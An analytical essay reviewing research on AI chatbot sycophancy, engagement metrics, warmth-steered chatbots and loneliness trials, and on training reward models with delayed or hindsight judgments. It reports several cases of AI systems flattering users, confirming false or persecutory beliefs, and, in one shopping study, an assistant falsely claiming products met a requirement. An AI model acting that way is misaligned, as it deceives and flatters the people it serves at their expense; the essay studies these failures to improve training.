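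Return visits are the equivalent of retention in games, and just as ambiguous. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. The games industry makes the same revealed preference argument about loot boxes. The argument is reasonable when someone returns to fix another spreadsheet, but weaker when he wants to hear again that his theory of physics is brilliant.

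The expert testing was closer to a playtest, because the testers used the product at length and could describe what bothered them. Unlike playtesters, they weren't drawn from the intended audience. They were the only ones to notice anything wrong before release, and OpenAI released the update despite their concerns, partly because nobody had turned those concerns into a number. A sharp rise in a sycophancy score would have been much harder to dismiss than a feeling. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

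Qualitative warnings don't always deserve more trust than numbers. Bungie was apparently right to ignore one about matchmaking, though it came from people who hadn't tried the system. OpenAI's testers had used the model, and they were judging whether it behaved as the company intended, not whether users would like it. Users could enjoy HH while the testers were correct that it was sycophantic. OpenAI treated the two findings as conflicting evidence about whether the model was good, and gave more weight to the users' approval.

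OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early and give feedback.

### Do people reward sycophancy?

Experiments can separate the effects of sycophancy from those of other changes in an update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people whose actions it endorsed ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers higher in quality,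 and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

The comparison in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues is rather extreme, because the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but a good adviser might offer neither. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often read neutral replies as approval.

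Their results also show that people's ratings of a reply can be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In another experiment, people read the same replies to an imaginary conflict, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but sycophantic replies changed their judgment of the conflict just as much whichever label they carried.

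Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In their study, 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so the sycophantic one's advantage probably didn't come from a friendlier manner. A developer who trained on the majority's choice would make the assistant more sycophantic for everyone, including the 45%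 who chose another one.

More sycophancy doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with three variants they created using system prompts. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. They also described 1,591 conflicts from both sides and counted how often each version told both people they weren't at fault. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

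| Version | Right answer after pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accuracy-first version clearly lowest for respect and satisfaction. But the strongly sycophantic version, which gave in on almost everything, was rated no higher than the unmodified model. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people objected to being contradicted or to how the accuracy-first version did it, because their prompts changed both.

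In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The emails improved by similar amounts whichever version people used, so the ratings from the first experiment would have been a poor guide to which version helped people write better.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra flattery can put people off. Researchers gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. The gap was 59 points for a more sycophantic version, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this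 was statistically weak.

Their study also gives some reason to worry less about ordinary levels of sycophancy. On average, the ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. But people in this study were choosing investments, while the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from questions about personal conflicts, such as whether you were right to stop speaking to your sister.

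Together, these experiments suggest that people reward agreement up to roughly the level current assistants already provide, and that more agreement adds little approval. That would help explain why training on approval can make a model sycophantic, yet users still complain when it goes too far. It also means developers can't rely on complaints to reveal moderate sycophancy.

A thumbs button doesn't ask users about uncritical agreement, and a more specific question might detect it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, with average ratings 2.32 standard deviations apart. People can evidently recognise uncritical agreement when asked about it.

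### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used thumbs ratings on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to study "disempowerment". They define this as being led into false beliefs, value judgments that aren't one's own, or actions that conflict with one's values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that he was being persecuted, declaring someone's partner toxic, or writing every message in a courtship.

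Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in roughly one in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The pattern was different when conversations showed signs that harm had already happened. Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average if they seemed to have adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The researchers often identified these cases through users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected and are weaker evidence for delayed ratings than they seem.

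Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average. A delayed rating would help with these users only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

The sample has other limits. People who click a thumb may differ from those who don't, and Anthropic notes that users are more likely to click one when a conversation is unusually good or bad. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

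Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour the same kind of conversation. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. If it had favoured disempowering answers, it would have picked them more often when it had more answers to choose from, but their share barely changed. This reward model was therefore better than raw thumbs ratings would have been, but it did not discourage disempowering answers.

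### What developers say they aim for

After the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say how it would measure this. A survey a month later or a count of renewed subscriptions could each be called a measure of long-term satisfaction, but renewals only measure retention over a longer period.

Wong describes the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and says ChatGPT should help users thrive and reach their goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley warned employees that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. The two aims are compatible if the extra visits come from people ChatGPT helps, but visits from people it doesn't help would raise the daily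 total just as much.

Anthropic says its newer models are less sycophantic, but that reducing sycophancy won't be enough. Users often ask directly for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplies them. The company wants to study patterns across a user's conversations, since its safeguards mostly work on one exchange at a time. Developers also no longer depend on human ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes examples generated from a written specification or constitution, though human feedback remains central. A written rule against flattery applies whether or not users enjoy being flattered, but any approval signal used alongside it can weaken its effect. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025.

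### Users who wanted the warmer model back

Many users were attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it as the default with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some said the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By October Altman was promising that ChatGPT could be friendly again, and users could choose its personality. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for a time, and users protested again when it announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day. It estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the number still using GPT-4o may have been several times higher.

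These users have a serious argument. They are mostly adults who have compared the models over months of use, far more experience than anyone gets in a split test. A developer that dismisses their preference because it distrusts approval as a measure is deciding for them what is good for them. Someone who lives alone may value a warm reply at the end of the day while knowing that the model praises everyone.

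OpenAI could offer a warm model that still tells users when they are wrong. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately and found that a warm, informal style didn't significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. But such a model might not satisfy everyone who misses GPT-4o. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots had the same instructions about tone, and most people still chose the one that agreed with them.

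We can't tell from the protests whether people enjoyed GPT-4o, felt driven to use it, or both. A user who says he has lost a friend might have enjoyed every conversation or spent weeks trying to cut back. To find out, researchers would have to follow people while they use a chatbot and measure liking and wanting separately.

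## A month with a warm chatbot: liking and wanting measured apart

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked people how much they liked a chatbot and how sad they were to part from it, to see whether the two would diverge, as liking and wanting do in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. They also controlled how warm each person's chatbot was by altering the model's internal calculations.

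### Setting warmth with a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's answers towards some trait. If h stands for the activations and v for the steering vector, the model continues its calculation from

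h + λv

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and v = (0.1, 0.4, −0.2). At λ = 0.5 the model would continue from (0.25, −0.8, 0.4). At λ = −1 it would continue from (0.1, −1.4, 0.7), which pushes its answers away from the trait.

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals anyone can inspect and alter. They trained v on about 16,000 examples, each with a warm and a cold answer to the same message. The warm answers contained humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Training changed only v and left the model itself alone. For each example, the algorithm computed a penalty:

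−log σ(0.1 × (W − C)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

W is how much adding v raises the log-probability of the warm answer, and C is the same for the cold answer. If W is 8 and C is −4, σ, the function also used in the Bradley-Terry formula, gives 0.77 and the penalty is 0.26. The algorithm sometimes, at random, subtracted v and favoured the cold answer instead, so that the same vector could be used to make answers warmer or colder.

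Telling the model in words to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate check with 297 people, chatbots seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and stayed about as coherent.

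The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its tone. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably got more flattery too, and the trial can't show whether they were responding to the warmth or the flattery.

### Twenty conversations

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters, such as health and relationships, or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, though memory made little difference.

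Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last day, and dropout was similar across the chatbot versions.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one session with a chatbot and answered more questions about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or twenty, so comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions of the chatbot.

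The table compares the two warm versions (λ above zero) with the two cold ones (λ below zero). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | When | Average lead of the warm versions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | After every conversation | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | After every conversation | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | After every conversation | 0.2 (no clear difference) |
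| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Fridays | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected to it and understood | Fridays | 10.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end of the month | 5.8 |

The averages for engagement don't show that the warm versions' lead shrank over the month. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from people growing to like the cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, so people tired of them only a little. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would still greatly overestimate the long-term appeal of warmth.

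The version at λ = 0.5 scored highest on both engagement and attachment, and people liked it more than the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also had an automated grader score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, fairly close to the most appealing setting.

As the engagement lead shrank, sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. People with warm chatbots also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only a single session, the chatbot's warmth made no clear difference to this a month later. Feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, whereas in a deepening friendship one would expect people to feel better understood as they grew sadder to part.

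### No gain in well-being from warmth

Kirk and colleagues combined standard questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact into two scores, for emotional and social health. After a month, people with warm and cold chatbots had the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The warm group's social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects in either direction.

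Warm chatbots left people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage faded over the month. The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy, although they had found their chatbots more likeable at first. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, so the gap may reflect a small benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing feelings.

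The well-being result compares warm chatbots with cold ones. It would look the same if both kinds had helped people equally or harmed them equally, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

### Four profiles and one extra case in 23

A stable average can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so the researchers estimated a separate trend in each for every participant. They measured liking by combining ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by the Friday question about sadness. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

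| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. Some overlap is expected because both trends were common. Sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both. The actual figure is lower because liking and sadness tended to move together. The 23% may still overstate how many people were in trouble, since even a very slight rise in sadness and fall in liking could put someone in this group, and it includes people who had cold chatbots.

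The difference between versions is more informative. The odds of showing this pattern were 1.28 times as high with a warm chatbot as with a cold one, or roughly 25% of people compared with 21%. The paper estimates one extra case for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

That estimate is shaky. The researchers got a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference runs from around zero to nearly nine percentage points, or from no extra cases to one in about 12 people. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have a firm prediction, but here the opposite result, that warmth protects people, would have mattered just as much. The evidence is better for warmth and emotional conversation together, which produced one extra case for every 11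 people compared with a cold chatbot that discussed policy (p = 0.002).

### Is sadness at parting a measure of wanting?

The profiles depend on how people responded to one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. On the first three Fridays the statement referred to a weekend without the chatbot, but on the fourth it referred to losing the chatbot for good. People might have agreed more strongly on the last Friday even if their attachment hadn't changed.

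Sadness can also come from liking. Someone who enjoys a holiday is sad when it ends, without feeling any urge that conflicts with her wishes. Another Friday statement came closer to an urge. It was about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the chatbot outside the scheduled conversations. The researchers combined responses to it with answers about using the chatbot's information or advice to measure reliance. The warm versions scored only 2.7 points higher on this measure, a barely significant difference (p = 0.042). The question about future companionship has another weakness as a measure of wanting, because a person who has had a good month may sensibly plan to do it again.

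Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and letting them leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so those who stayed gave up time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (66 points against 36), which suggests that the sadness question measures something real. But people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates on average. Goodbyes were most common at λ = 0.5, and they were also fairly common with the coldest version. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. Some may have hoped for a friendlier ending.

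The trial also couldn't measure whether people would choose to come back, because the researchers set the schedule and paid participants to keep to it. A person who couldn't stay away looked the same in the records as one who was there for the money. Participants also didn't have to say whether they wanted to use the chatbot less. So the trial provides good evidence that warmth appeals most at first and increases attachment, but weaker evidence that wanting separates from liking, and very little evidence about compulsive use.

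### Assigned topics and freely chosen minutes

An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did measure compulsive use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, a score that covers excessive and compulsive use.

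None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported several effects, including less loneliness among people who used a voice chatbot, but the revised abstract omits them. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

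That pattern doesn't show that longer use made them worse off. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week might make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Use was also light, at 5.3 minutes a day on average and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user. Loneliness fell slightly over the month across all conditions, but so did time with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't separate either change from the effect of holidays or the season.

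The random assignment did affect whom people wanted to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 981 people. The share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those with a free choice, but hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Neither result is evidence of compulsion by itself, because people also change their preferences when they discover that something works for them.

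Shi and colleagues also found that choice affects how much people like a conversation. In two laboratory experiments, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then talked for five minutes to whichever the researchers assigned. They rated AI conversations clearly better than human ones only if they had preferred the AI. An automated grader rated the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not people had preferred the AI. Trials that assign everyone a chatbot may therefore underestimate how much its usual users enjoy it.

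Studies of people who already use companion chatbots avoid that problem, but they can't establish cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, but intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 1,182 Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through reduced contact with people. Only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the 63% who were missing.

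### A chatbot, a stranger, a diary or nothing

Researchers need a comparison group to learn whether a chatbot helps or harms. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 students took part. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot or wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

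PsyPost reports that students' negative moods eased immediately after texting with either a chatbot or a human, but the improvements with the chatbot didn't lead to less loneliness. A rating at the end of each chat would have made the effects of chatbot and human conversations look more alike than they were.

Researchers in France found a worse result for chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people assigned to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which gives the sample as 12,365 people, reports that the AI group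 nonetheless rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that people can have pleasant conversations with a chatbot and still have a worse month. But the chatbot may not be the cause. The participants knew what the researchers had asked them to do, and thinking about personal problems every day for a month might lower anyone's spirits. A comparison group that wrote about those problems in a diary would have tested for that effect. Many participants also wouldn't have chosen to confide in an AI, which matters given what Shi and colleagues found about choice.

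An older experiment points the other way. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a companion chatbot they had built. According to the newspaper To Vima, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week, and the ratings of those who used the companion daily fell by an average of 16 points.

The three results conflict less than they seem to. A week of daily ratings can pick up a brief lift that has faded by the time researchers ask about the past month. A companion may also lose some of its appeal after the first week, as Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots did. The Canadian and French experiments differ mainly in size. With about 100 students in each group, the Canadian experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The French team calculated in its registration, *Generative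 AI Use and Loneliness*, that its design could detect differences as small as 0.06. The Canadian experiment could therefore have missed a slight increase in loneliness, and the French effects could be real but too small to matter to most people.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

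The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported, but the hours they worked didn't clearly differ. Their general emotional state didn't improve. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and autonomous.

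Some health researchers think an improvement must reach half a standard deviation for people to notice it, and an effect of 0.10 is a fifth of that. The participants also knew how long their break was and may have expected it to do them good. Of the two-week participants who finished the study, about 19% broke the rules at least once, which would tend to shrink the measured effect. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the main study's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

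Adding personal conversations made people lonelier in the French experiment, and removing everyday use made them less lonely in the abstinence experiment. The two experiments concern different activities, however, and the abstinence result suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to be warm to reduce contact with other people. Someone who used to ask a neighbour how to fix a tap can now get an impersonal answer from an assistant. If practical help displaces company in this way, both warm and cold chatbots could do it, which would fit with Kirk and colleagues finding no difference in social health between their versions.

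### Finding compulsion, and what it costs

Kirk and colleagues' design is the best of these for measuring liking and wanting separately. It records both repeatedly in the same person, and random assignment shows whether the chatbot's manner affects either. An abstinence experiment is better suited to separating satisfaction from compulsion, because people are free to return afterwards. Researchers can then see whether they go back to about as much use as they want, as satisfied users do, or to more than they want, as compulsive users do.

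At the follow-up in Zhao and colleagues' study, the two-week group reported less AI use than the one-day group. ChatGPT's own records, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no clear difference between the groups, and neither did scores for problematic use. The researchers didn't collect data on how much each person had wanted to use AI after the break, so they couldn't tell whether those who returned to their old habits were content or had failed to cut down.

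A better version would combine the two designs. Before the break, researchers would ask people how many minutes a day they want to use the assistant. During it, they would ask about urges to use it and any relief at not having it, as abstinence studies of games need to do. A month later, they would compare actual use with that target and ask again how much people enjoyed their conversations. Use well above the target, with little enjoyment, would be a much stronger sign of compulsion than sadness on a Friday afternoon. Researchers would also have to ask people why they exceeded their target, because some would do so for ordinary reasons, such as a new job that requires more writing.

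The money is a minor obstacle. Zhao and colleagues paid up to $102 to each person in the two-week group and $28 to each person in the one-day group. The total would have been about $40,000 if everyone had finished and complied. Time is a bigger obstacle for a company that releases new models every few months, because the study took five weeks from first survey to last. The break also deprives people of a tool they use for work. Zhao and colleagues found no clear change in working hours, but they didn't measure how much people got done.

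The most serious drawback is who takes part. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would have wanted $400. The French team planned to ask participants how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI for personal matters for a week. Asking everyone screened this question would at least show what sort of users an abstinence experiment leaves out. The amount wouldn't identify compulsive users by itself, since a person might ask for $400 because the conversations comfort her or because she has tried to stop and knows she can't.

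## Putting delayed and reflective judgments into reward models

A developer can learn from experiments like these that an assistant keeps people talking for longer than they want. The developer still has to choose what to train the next version on, and people's first reactions are the easiest data to collect. Developers could instead train a reward model on delayed ratings or more considered answers. Few have published attempts at this, so much of the evidence comes from research on social media feeds and simulated shoppers.

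### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how a platform that is trying to make its users happy can make them worse off if it only watches what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

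In their model, a user works through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Her impulsive self doesn't look ahead. With probability p an item appeals to it, and she goes on to the next one even if her reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The expected number of items in a session, T, and the session's expected net value, S, are

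T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session she wanted and the second covers the items she consumes after that. Those extra items make the session longer and reduce its value. If S would be negative, she stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
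| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 items to 14 whether the content has become more interesting or just more moreish, so a platform that records only session length can't tell the two apart. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, use rises steadily until the user quits "cold turkey".

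Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. If v rose by the same amount as p in this example, the session's value would peak at about 12 items and fall to zero at about 24. Longer sessions would indicate more value up to about 12 items and less value after that.

The model describes feeds, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) applies a similar split to a therapy chatbot, where the user's reflective self decides whether to start a conversation and the impulsive self decides how long it lasts.

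### When 60% becomes 52%

Suppose an assistant can answer in style A or style B. People choose A in 60% of comparisons during their first session, but in only 52% after a month with both. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two styles' reward scores is ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of comparisons A wins. The gap is 0.41 in the first session and 0.08 after a month, so a reward model trained on first-session choices gives A about five times the advantage it has after a month.

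This matters most when the developer combines rewards. If style B is more accurate and a separate accuracy reward gives it a lead of 0.2, A's combined reward is 0.21 higher than B's with first-session data but 0.12 lower with the later data. These numbers are invented, but the appeal of warm chatbots faded in much the same way in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

A change over a month may not mean that people have reconsidered. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there!", at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Leaving out only the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for nearly one prompt in five. If raters simply became more careless over the month, A's share would also drift towards 50%. A developer could check for this by having some people repeat a comparison the next day, at both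 the start and the end of the month.

Developers can also collect reflective judgments without a delay. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help people work out how they want an AI system to act. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps ordinary comparisons but gives less weight to those in which the rater was probably biased, for example towards immediate rewards. Both methods may correct for haste, but raters still don't learn whether the advice worked.

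### Surveys in social media feeds

Social media companies have more experience combining what users do with what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far the two differ on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

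Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed considerably more anger. When the researchers picked the ten tweets each person had rated highest, anger and partisan hostility fell, but mostly because the new selection dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences can be partisan too, so training on them wouldn't remove every bias that engagement rewards.

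*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were surveying users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Platforms survey few users, so they train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers.

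Some effects of ranking changes reversed over time. Facebook took some quality measures out of the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but watch time had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the wrong version, even for a company that cared only about activity.

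Effects on people's lives are harder to detect. Changes to ranking have usually moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A study would need about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05.

### Giving raters simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, looked for a way to show raters the outcome without making them wait for it. They trained small language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on the assistant. A larger model played the shopper, decided what to buy and judged which of two assistants had served it better. It made this judgment right after deciding in one form of training, and after finding out whether the product met its requirement in the other.

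When assistants were trained on immediate judgments, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit to them fell. One of these assistants told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. The benefit score is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

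| Result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

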